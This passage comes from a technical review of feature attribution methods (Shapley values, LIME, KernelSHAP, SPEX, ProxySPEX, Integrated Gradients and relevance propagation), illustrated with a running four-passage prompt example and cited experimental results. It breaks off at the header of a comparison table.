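If we draw the missing values from data, we must decide whether they should be consistent with the remaining features. Suppose a bank's model computes a score of 2x₁, where x₁ is the applicant's income. The applicant's file also contains x₂, the average income in their neighbourhood, which the model does not use. Both variables are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is 0.8. An applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1 scores 2.

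If we draw a missing income from all applicants, regardless of where they live, its average is 0. If we draw it only from applicants in similar neighbourhoods, its average is 0.8. The scores are then:

| Features kept | Breaking the correlation | Respecting the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 2 | 2 |
| Neighbourhood | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over the two possible orders of adding them. When we break the correlation, income adds 2 in either order and the neighbourhood adds nothing, so they receive 2 and 0. When we respect it, income adds 2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, for an average of 1.2. The neighbourhood adds 1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.8. The neighbourhood thus receives 40% of the credit, although the model never uses it. For an applicant with the same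 income in a poor neighbourhood, where x₂ = −1, the neighbourhood would receive −0.8 and income 2.8.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call the version that breaks the correlation interventional and the one that preserves it observational. The usual objection to the observational version, as in the example, is that it can credit features the model does not use. The objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on combinations of feature values that may be impossible. Chen and colleagues argue that neither is correct in general, because the two suit different purposes.

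Their example of when to break the correlation is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model on real loan data, ranked each applicant's features by both methods and set the top features to their average values one at a time. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This is not very surprising, because in a linear model the interventional score is the feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average changes the output by exactly that amount. Still, the interventional score is the right quantity for this applicant, who would gain nothing from moving to a richer neighbourhood if the bank's model ignored where applicants live.

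The case for respecting the correlation comes from biology, where researchers care less about one particular model than about which genes matter. Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a type of model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they spread credit over the whole group. But interventional scores gave a similar benefit with a different type of model, which spreads its own coefficients over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the calculations for the observational scores took six hours.

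Observational credit for an unused feature can also be a useful warning. If a bank removes a sensitive column from its model but keeps closely related ones, the column's interventional score is zero, but its observational score may show that the model still depends on it indirectly. The observational score would be misleading as a description of which columns the model takes as input.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third option, which accounts for why the features are correlated. In the bank example, suppose that living in a rich neighbourhood raises people's incomes. Setting the neighbourhood to 1 then changes the expected income, and the neighbourhood again receives 0.8. If people instead choose their neighbourhood according to their income, or if a third factor affects both, changing the neighbourhood doesn't affect income, and the neighbourhood receives 0. This option fits many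 practical questions better, but it requires causal knowledge that the data alone may not provide. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the interventional and observational versions as a source of controversy. The two versions give the same result if the features are independent.

The same issue arises with text and images, though it is harder to see. If we replaced passage B with a plausible report written by a language model, the new report might well give the correct year, because passage A contains it. B's information would then still be in the prompt. A placeholder avoids this but gives the model a less natural input.

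### Inputs unlike the training data

Masking often produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on, such as photographs with grey squares or sentences with half their words missing. The model still returns a number for them, but it was never trained on what that number should be. If covering part of a picture with a grey square lowers the predicted probability of "dog", the covered part may have contained evidence of a dog, or the square itself may have lowered the probability.

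Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this common way of putting the problem misses the main point. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while its output on unfamiliar inputs also depends on things like its random initial weights. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and each prediction is explained by replacing the word with a mask token and comparing the two outputs. The training data never contained a mask token, so the output for the masked input, which every comparison relies on, is largely arbitrary.

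One study compared five ways of removing tokens from the input of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to classify sentences. It removed the same random tokens each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the method of removal. The two best methods were replacing tokens with a mask token and blocking the model's attention to them. Replacing them with zeros was up to 10 percentage points worse. Averaging over likely words predicted by another model was also often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is unexpected because it should produce the most natural sentences. One possible reason is that a likely word can be evidence for the wrong answer, so accuracy may depend on more than how unfamiliar the input is.

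As a remedy, Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every sentence to the training data, with many of its tokens removed and the same correct label. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs and only 0.7 points less accurate on normal ones. The differences between the methods of removal almost disappeared.

The attributions, meanwhile, often looked worse, because it became harder to find small subsets that preserved the prediction or whose removal destroyed it. Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary models make such subsets look better than they are, because an unfamiliar input can easily push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. This may be their most important result for anyone who searches for subsets, since a thorough search will find these odd reactions more often than a careless one.

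Retraining is not always possible, and it produces a new model, so it does not explain decisions the old one already made. Bassan and colleagues also point out that random masking does not determine which features to hide or how many. Hiding the decisive words while keeping the label could harm the model's performance. They instead train a model to select a sufficient subset of features itself.

### Filling the gap with something plausible

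Another remedy is to leave the model unchanged and make the inputs more natural. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *LIME-LLM* that deleting words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". They instead have a large language model fill the gaps without changing any other words. Half of the new sentences are meant to preserve the classifier's prediction and half to reverse it.

On 150 short texts, the resulting scores matched the words people had marked as important better than LIME's scores did, and slightly better than those from Integrated Gradients. For film reviews, the agreement was 0.681, against 0.665 for Integrated Gradients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But agreement with people does not show that the classifier uses the same words, especially here, because the language model that fills the gaps is given the target label. The scores may therefore partly reflect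 which words the language model associates with that label.

For pictures, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills removed areas with the output of a diffusion image generator. It had to leave out classes that the generator could not draw well, and to remove patches of 16 by 16 pixels because removing single pixels caused problems. It also removed at most half of each picture, because the generator often filled larger gaps with another object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers natural replacements the principled solution, but notes that they require a second model, which also has to be checked.

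### Mask tokens and deletion in current models

Recent papers disagree about whether replacing a word with a mask token is enough to remove it. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* claims that the mask removes the word's meaning without making the input unfamiliar to the model. That seems doubtful for most language models, which generate text from left to right and do not learn to fill in masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such models from its own diffusion language model, which learns to predict masked tokens at every position, so the mask comes to represent the absence of information. Left-to-right models have no such placeholder, and zeros or padding are unfamiliar to them.

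Deletion may be less harmful to modern models than to the small classifiers of 2021. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) gradually removed words from programming tasks and found that models such as Claude Sonnet 4 kept solving them until about 80% of the words were gone. This suggests that broken text does not confuse these models much. However, the function names left in the prompt were often enough for a model to recognise the task and produce the usual solution. Attribution by deletion can then make a sentence seem unimportant because the model could guess what it said.

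The seriousness of these problems depends on the choice of units. Deleting single words from passage B leaves a damaged text, whereas deleting the whole passage leaves an ordinary prompt with three passages, much like those the model has seen before. Prompts made up of separate documents are therefore among the easier cases, provided it is enough to know which document mattered. Parts of a photograph cannot be removed so cleanly.

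## Scoring features by removing them

The most direct way to score features is to run the model on masked inputs and see how v(S) changes. This requires no access to the model's internals. The methods differ in which subsets they try and how they turn the results into scores, but all of them assume that a baseline has already been chosen.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time from the full input and scores each feature by the resulting drop in v, v(U) − v(U∖{i}). It needs only n + 1 model runs for n features. Sliding a grey square over a photograph to occlude one patch at a time is a version of this method. The method is still in use. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool that offers occlusion alongside two gradient-based methods.

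In the bridge example, removing A or B leaves the score at 0.9, so each gets 0. Removing C or D lowers it to 0.6, so each gets 0.3.

The zeros can be misleading. Suppose the user had supplied only A and B. The answer would then depend entirely on the passages, with a probability of 0.6 with them and 0 without them. But deleting either passage leaves the other, so both would again score 0. Any evidence that appears twice can score 0 for this reason, which is likely when several documents cover the same event. Someone tracing a false claim might take a row of zeros to mean that the claim came from the model's training. One extra run with all the passages removed shows whether the claim depends on them.

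Leave-one-out is the right method for a narrower question, namely what would happen if one deleted this passage and changed nothing else.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes several features at once, so it also tries prompts in which the duplicate is missing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for a single input:

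1. Draw N random masks, choosing first how many features to keep and then which ones.
2. Run the model on each masked input and record the score.
3. Give each mask a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the full input and σ is a setting called the kernel width. Masks that remove little therefore count more.
4. Select at most K features with the Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, then fit the coefficients of those K features by weighted least squares.

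The coefficients are the scores. K limits the length of the explanation, while N determines the amount of computation and how much the scores vary from one run to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 masks in one example and considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, demonstrates several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A simple check is to repeat the procedure with new masks and see whether the ranking changes.

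The kernel width affects what the scores mean. Suppose we run all 16 subsets of the four passages once and set no limit K. If every subset has the same weight, the linear fit gives all four passages a score of 0.225. If each removed passage halves the weight, A and B get 0.11 and C and D get 0.24. As the width shrinks towards zero, the scores approach the leave-one-out values, which are 0 for A and B and 0.3 for C and D. A and B matter most in prompts where other evidence is missing, and a narrow kernel gives those prompts almost no weight. None of these results is wrong, but a LIME score is hard to interpret without knowing the width.

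LIME has helped expose bad classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a model that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The most important words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset.

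A linear model will also fit badly, whatever its coefficients, if the features interact strongly even near the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled masks and showing the result to the user. The choice of units limits what the explanation can show. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", covering parts of the picture cannot reveal that the colour was responsible.

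LIME also has versions for language models. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) explains the output of GPT-4o mini using a smaller open model. On 50 questions, its scores agreed only modestly with hand labels of the influential words, though better than the scores from an earlier method by Dehghani and colleagues.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, the rule from game theory that SHAP approximates, removes the need to choose a kernel width. To compute it, one starts with an empty input, adds the features one by one, and records how much each one changes the score when it arrives. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of SHAP, defines a feature's Shapley value as its average effect over all possible orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same features come first gives the usual formula:

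φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The four passages can be added in 24 orders. Passage A adds 0.6 if it comes before B and before at least one of C and D. This happens in 10 orders, so A's Shapley value is 10 × 0.6 / 24 = 0.25. Passage C adds 0.9 in the 2 orders that begin with D and then C, and 0.3 in the 10 other orders in which D comes before it, so its value is (1.8 + 3) / 24 = 0.20. B has the same value as A, and D has the same value as C. The four values sum to 0.9, the score of the full prompt.

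Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, list four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the scores add up to v(U) − v(∅), the difference between the full and the empty input.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset of the others get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets 0.
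- Linearity: if one adds two score functions together, each feature's scores add up too.

Leave-one-out violates efficiency in the example because its scores add up to only 0.6. Linearity is useful for long responses because, if the score is a log-probability, a passage's Shapley value for the whole response is the sum of its values for the tokens. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the same scores from a slightly different list of axioms. Their list includes consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset as before. People disagree about whether an explanation should satisfy such axioms.

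The methods so far give these scores in the example:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Linear fit, weight halved for each removed passage | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Passages A and B have the highest Shapley values, but as a pair they score only 0.6, against 0.9 for C and D. The values are exact, so more careful estimation would not help. A and B each get their value from orders in which they are added before the other, since once one is present, the other adds nothing. Leave-one-out happens to pick the better pair, but it also ranks C and D as the best single passages, and either of them alone scores 0.

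### KernelSHAP and the cost of exact values

The Shapley formula uses every subset of features, so an exact calculation needs v(S) for all 2ⁿ subsets. That is about a million model runs for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Without knowledge of how the model works, one cannot skip any subset, because changing its value would change the scores. Some models have a structure that allows a shortcut. For decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values quickly.

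For other models, Lundberg and Lee found a way to obtain Shapley values from LIME's linear regression. The regression must include all the features, with no limit K, and use a particular weight for each subset:

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

Here C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full input, which forces the linear model to match the outputs for both exactly, so the scores add up to the difference between those outputs. With four passages, the weight is 1/4 for subsets of one or three passages and 1/8 for pairs. Fitting the regression to all the subsets gives scores of 0.25 each for A and B and 0.20 each for C and D, as before.

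These weights are symmetric, so a prompt with one passage counts as much as a prompt with three, whereas LIME's kernel always gives more weight to nearly complete prompts. This difference explains why A and B score highest under the Shapley value, since they matter most when little else is present.

The exact regression still needs every subset of features, so Lundberg and Lee's practical method, KernelSHAP, uses a sample of subsets. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that this is equivalent to drawing subsets with probabilities proportional to their weights and then fitting an ordinary linear regression. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP was more accurate than averaging over randomly chosen feature orders for the same number of model runs.

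Later work has improved the sampling, often by running the model on each sampled subset and also on its complement, the features left out. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(U∖S). The sum of sufficiency and necessity depends on the same differences, so both scores use the same information about the model, although they can favour different passages.

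Another improvement is to include interactions in the regression, even if one wants only a score for each feature. *PolySHAP* (2026) does this for KernelSHAP, and Fumagalli and colleagues' own method, OddSHAP, includes only the interactions that appear important. With 10,000 model runs, adding about 1,000 interaction terms reduced the error in the Shapley values at least sixfold compared with a linear fit. With about 100 runs per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight test problems, though it was no better than an earlier method on the text and image classifiers. Such advances bring the estimates closer to the exact values, but in the bridge example the exact values would still put A and B first.

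### What single scores hide

An interaction score measures how strongly features interact. For two features i and j, added to a subset T that contains neither, it is:

v(T∪{i,j}) − v(T∪{i}) − v(T∪{j}) + v(T)

If T is empty, C and D have an interaction of 0.9 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.9, because neither is useful without the other. A and B have an interaction of 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.6, because they duplicate each other. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over which other features are present, as can be done for single features. It is 0.5 for C and D, −0.4 for A and B, and −0.1 for each mixed pair, such as A and C.

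The Shapley value splits every interaction equally among its members. C gets 0.45, half of the 0.9 it produces together with D, and loses 0.25 because A and B provide some of the same evidence. The resulting value of 0.20 does not show how it arose. Four passages that always add 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 to the score, whatever else is in the prompt, would have the same Shapley values as A, B, C and D. But in that case the first two would be the best pair.

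The same thing happens in ordinary language. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a sentiment classifier reading "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which don't show that the two words are positive only in combination. In a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, the same researchers found a positive interaction between the dog and the ball, which both contributed to the caption "A dog playing with a basketball". Different parts of the dog had negative interactions, like passages A and B, because a model can recognise a dog without seeing all of it.

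Interactions are difficult to score because there are so many possible ones. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. Methods that estimate a score for every group up to a given size quickly require too much computation.

### SPEX

Kang and colleagues avoid listing the groups. Their method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), is the one that identified the four words in the trolley problem. It uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites v(S) as a sum with one term for each group T of features:

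v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)ᵏ

Here k is the number of features in T that the mask removes, so the term changes sign whenever the mask removes one more of them. The coefficient F(T) measures how strongly the output follows this pattern. There are as many coefficients as subsets, so the transform alone does not reduce the work. It does so only if few coefficients are large (sparsity) and those few belong to small groups of features.

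SPEX chooses its masks in batches so that it can compute 256 sums of coefficients from the results of each batch. Since few coefficients are large, many sums should contain only one large coefficient. To find out which group of features that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the batch with a fixed set of features switched between kept and removed in every mask. The coefficient changes sign if the switched set contains an odd number of the group's members. After SPEX repeats this with several different sets, the pattern of sign changes identifies the group.

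The smaller coefficients in the sum act as noise and can make some of the signs wrong. Kang and colleagues therefore take the flips from an error-correcting code, a technique developed for sending messages over noisy channels. Once SPEX has identified a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other sums, which may isolate others.

The number of model runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The main experiments used 31,488 runs for inputs of 93 to 215 features and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992. The method is pointless for very small inputs, where one can try every subset (11 features have only 2,048).

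To test the result, Kang and colleagues predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random masks per input. They measured the accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. They call this measure faithfulness. The table compares SPEX with the better of LIME and the equal-weight linear fit:

| Task | Features | Best single-feature fit | SPEX |
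|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Questions about several Wikipedia articles | 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Questions about several Wikipedia articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 |

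SHAP did far worse, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews. Shapley values are meant to divide up one output, not to predict others, so this isn't necessarily a failing. The measure also favours SPEX somewhat, because random masks remove about half of the input and SPEX learns from such inputs, while LIME concentrates on nearly complete ones. A higher R² therefore doesn't guarantee a better prediction of how a small edit to the prompt would change the output.

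On inputs of moderate length (32 to 63 sentences), a simpler regression that included every pair did just as well as SPEX, scoring 0.59 against 0.57. SPEX has the advantage on longer inputs, where there are too many groups to list.

In a test closer to practical use, another model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered the modified trolley problem correctly only 11.8% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to words such as "pulling" and "lever". SPEX also gave negative scores to many words in a final sentence about not having stretched before pulling the lever. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence is, if anything, a reason to give the correct answer. SPEX correctly identified the sentence as harmful to accuracy, but most of the errors had some other cause.

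The evidence for sparsity is fairly good. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX reached an R² of 0.82 with an average of 114 coefficients, fewer than the number of words. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that the vast majority of interactions in language models were close to zero. On the question-answering tasks, however, SPEX left a third to a half of the variation unexplained for most input lengths. Either the important interactions in those tasks are less sparse or SPEX needs more runs to find them.

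### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by also assuming hierarchy, which means that if a group of features matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. C and D satisfy this in the bridge example, because they have a strong effect together and each also has an average effect of 0.225.

To test the assumption, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until it described the model's behaviour with an R² above 0.9. They then removed one member at a time from each important group, and the smaller group was also important in more than 80% of cases. They tested only inputs on which SPEX could describe the model well, so hierarchy may be less common elsewhere.

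ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and then trains a proxy model to predict the scores from the masks. The proxy consists of gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A decision tree might first check whether the mask keeps C and, if so, whether it keeps D. It therefore tends to find an interaction by first checking one of its members, which works well if hierarchy holds. ProxySPEX can then calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients without running the original model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the predictions.

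Butler and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, using between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks for n features. For 100 features, this is about 1,300 to 5,300 runs, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX. ProxySPEX predicted the model's output 15% to 25% more accurately than the Lasso, a single-feature method trained on the same masks. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, but was only about three times faster for a small text classifier and five times faster for an image–text model, because fitting the trees also takes time.

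The proxy also helps with choosing subsets, where single scores worked badly in the bridge example. Because it predicts v(S) for any S, we can use it to search for the features whose joint removal would change the output most. Removing the features that Butler and colleagues found this way changed the real model's output over 20% more than removing those with the largest Lasso coefficients.

ProxySPEX is weaker when hierarchy fails. In a simulation where groups of five features mattered but their subgroups had no effect, the boosted trees performed poorly. The scores also include any errors the trees make, because ProxySPEX reports the trees' interactions.

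*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem. Its method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees, but it can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the result. Across 54 datasets, it was more accurate than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions. The correction is noisy, so the researchers recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features.

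Most of these comparisons measure the distance from the exact interaction scores, so they show that ProxySHAP computes the scores more accurately, but not that the scores explain the model well. In one experiment on 200 pairs of images and captions, Thies and colleagues instead removed and restored features in order of importance and recorded how the output of the image–text model CLIP changed. ProxySHAP again did better than ProxySPEX, but the correction brought no improvement and made the calculation about ten times slower.

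### When each method is worth its cost

The number of model runs is usually the main expense. For an input with 100 features, the figures from the papers imply roughly the following:

| Method | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 |
| LIME, with the original example's setting | 5,000 |
| Shapley values, at 100 runs per feature | 10,000 |
| SPEX | 20,000 |
| Every subset | About 10³⁰ |

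With up to about ten features, it makes sense to run the model on every subset. Ten passages require 1,024 runs, which give every score in this section exactly, along with the best subset of each size. Many prompts with a handful of retrieved documents are small enough for this.

For longer inputs, leave-one-out is a reasonable first pass, especially for deciding whether to delete a particular passage. Shapley values are worth the extra runs when the scores have to add up to the output, or when the model is a decision tree and exact values are quick to compute. They are a poor choice for finding a short list of passages that together reproduce the answer.

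To help decide whether to look for interactions, one can fit a linear model and boosted trees to the same random masks and compare their predictions on held-out masks. If the trees predict much better, the interactions matter and the single scores are probably incomplete. If the two do about equally well, the linear scores are easier to read. The full computation SPEX requires now seems justified mainly when one suspects interactions without hierarchy, which boosted trees tend to miss.

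Sometimes modeling interactions adds little. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads, a type of internal component, that matter for mathematics. A method that ignores interactions searched all 1,024 heads in 300 runs and did about as well as ProxySPEX, which models interactions, did with 500 runs on 96 heads. Individual scores were enough for this task, which was only to find a few important heads. However, ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original number of runs, and heads are not input features.

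## Scoring features from gradients and attention

Finding a gradient takes much less computation than running the model many times on masked inputs. One backward pass, which works back from the output through the network's layers, gives the gradient of the score with respect to every input number, but it requires access to the model's internals.

### Gradients and saturation

Gradient saliency scores each feature by the size of its gradient. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which amounts to replacing the network with a linear model that has the same slope at that input.

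That approximation fails where the output has levelled off, a problem researchers call saturation. The function min(x, 5) equals 5 at x = 8 and 0 at x = 0, so x accounts for the whole output. Yet the gradient at x = 8 is 0, so both methods give x a score of 0.

Unofficial Google Data Science scaled the brightness of a photograph of a fireboat up from black and found that the classifier's score levelled off at about 20% of the original brightness. At full brightness, the score was almost 1, but gradient times input added up to only 0.000046 over all the pixels. The pixels the method highlighted included an irrelevant area below a bridge.

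### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x. If the baseline is a black image, the picture gradually brightens along the path. The score of feature i is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output and α is the fraction of the path covered so far. For min(x, 5) at x = 8 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first five-eighths of the path and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.625, and multiplying it by 8 gives the correct score of 5.

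In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

The small changes in F along the path add up to the total change, so the exact scores satisfy the completeness identity:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores should add up to the difference between the two outputs. If they don't, the number of steps, m, is probably too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

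With a black baseline, black pixels receive no attribution, just as a grey placeholder hides the importance of a grey road. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but add that this is not sufficient. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its "elephant" score is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the attributions might reflect it as well as the input.

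The method can reveal odd patterns. Sundararajan and colleagues found that, in a network that classified questions by answer type, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

### The connection to Shapley values

A passage is either in the prompt or not, so v(S) has no gradient. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a smooth version of v that the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972, the multilinear extension. Each passage gets a number between 0 and 1, which is its probability of being in the prompt, and the extension is the expected score when one includes the passages independently with those probabilities. For the bridge example, with a, b, c and d as the four probabilities, it is:

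f(a, b, c, d) = 0.9cd + 0.6(1 − cd)(a + b − ab)

If all four probabilities equal t, the gradient is 0.6(1 − t)(1 − t²) for each of A and B, and 0.9t − 1.2t² + 0.6t³ for each of C and D.

| t | Gradient for A | Gradient for C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

Integrating the gradients from t = 0 to t = 1 gives 0.25 for A and 0.20 for C, which are their Shapley values. Owen proved that this integral gives the Shapley values for any v. At t = 1, where the rest of the prompt is certain to be present, the gradients are the leave-one-out scores of 0 for A and 0.30 for C. A scores 0 because B already supplies the same evidence, which is a form of saturation. At t = 0.5, the gradients match the linear fit with equal weights. These methods therefore differ in how much of the rest of the prompt is present when they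 measure a passage's effect.

The example also shows why the number of steps matters. With four steps, the numerical sum gives A 0.18 and C 0.23, which reverses their order. The four scores add up to 0.825 instead of 0.9, so the completeness check detects the problem. With twenty steps, A gets 0.235 and C gets 0.207, which is the right order, and the total is 0.885.

On a real language model, Integrated Gradients scales all the embeddings of the prompt by the same factor, whereas the multilinear extension averages over ordinary prompts with some passages missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies Integrated Gradients with the Aumann–Shapley rule, which economists use to share costs that vary continuously. Its results can differ from Shapley values. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is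 the smaller number all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half the credit because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these two answers somewhat subjective.

### When completeness fails

Completeness depends on the output changing smoothly along the path. Mixture-of-experts language models violate this condition. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many alternative blocks, called experts. As the embeddings change along the path, the router may switch to different experts, which makes the output jump. Gradients miss such jumps. If an output jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along the path and is flat elsewhere, its gradient is 0 on both sides of the jump, so the scores add up to 0 instead of 1. The conditions for completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022)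 rule out such functions.

Nguyen measured the size of the problem in the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. The residual is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. Over 60 questions, the median residual was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps did not reliably help. Nguyen then froze the routing, so that every point on the path used the experts the router had chosen for the real input. The median residual fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. With frozen routing, however, the scores no longer include a token's influence on which experts the router chooses.

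The rankings were still better than chance. Nguyen found that removing the highest-ranked tokens first beat random order for 91% of the output tokens tested, and restoring them first did so for 78%. The residual correlated only weakly with a ranking's performance on these tests (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22).

A method can satisfy completeness and still rank features poorly, because completeness concerns the total of the scores and a ranking depends only on their order. Halving every score breaks completeness but leaves the ranking unchanged. In the bridge example, giving 0.9 to passage D and nothing to the others would satisfy completeness, although D alone does not produce the answer. Liu and colleagues also found that satisfying axioms does not guarantee a useful ranking. They ranked features by their importance to a model's overall performance, removed the top ones and retrained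 the model. Exact Shapley values, which satisfy all four axioms, gave the best ranking in only one of the four settings where they could compute them.

An axiom matters most when the application relies on it. An insurer dividing a premium among an applicant's characteristics needs completeness, because the shares must add up to the premium. Someone looking for the passage behind a false claim needs the right passage near the top of the list, which completeness doesn't guarantee. Nguyen's rankings beat random order, but that doesn't show they were good, because a poor ranking can do the same.

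### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it divides up the output score instead of computing slopes. It passes the score back one layer at a time. Each neuron's share is called its relevance, and the shares in each layer add up to roughly the original score. If a neuron has a relevance of 5 and a value of 10, of which one input contributed 6 and another 4, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and 2.

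This rule works for layers that add up weighted inputs, but transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also multiply computed quantities together. Their attention layers update each token's internal representation with a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. The model also computes the attention weights in this average anew for every input, so credit for the result could go to the vectors, the weights or both.

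An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the vectors. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the vector. The weight's half then goes back to the token representations that determined it, so a word can get credit for directing attention to another word as well as for its own content. The method needs only one backward pass because software can implement its rules by modifying the ordinary gradient calculation.

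Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on several models. The two Llama columns below give the difference in the model's output between removing the least important tokens first and removing the most important first, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of questions for which the top-ranked token was in the answer marked in the text.

| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word on Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token in the answer |
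|---|---|---|---|
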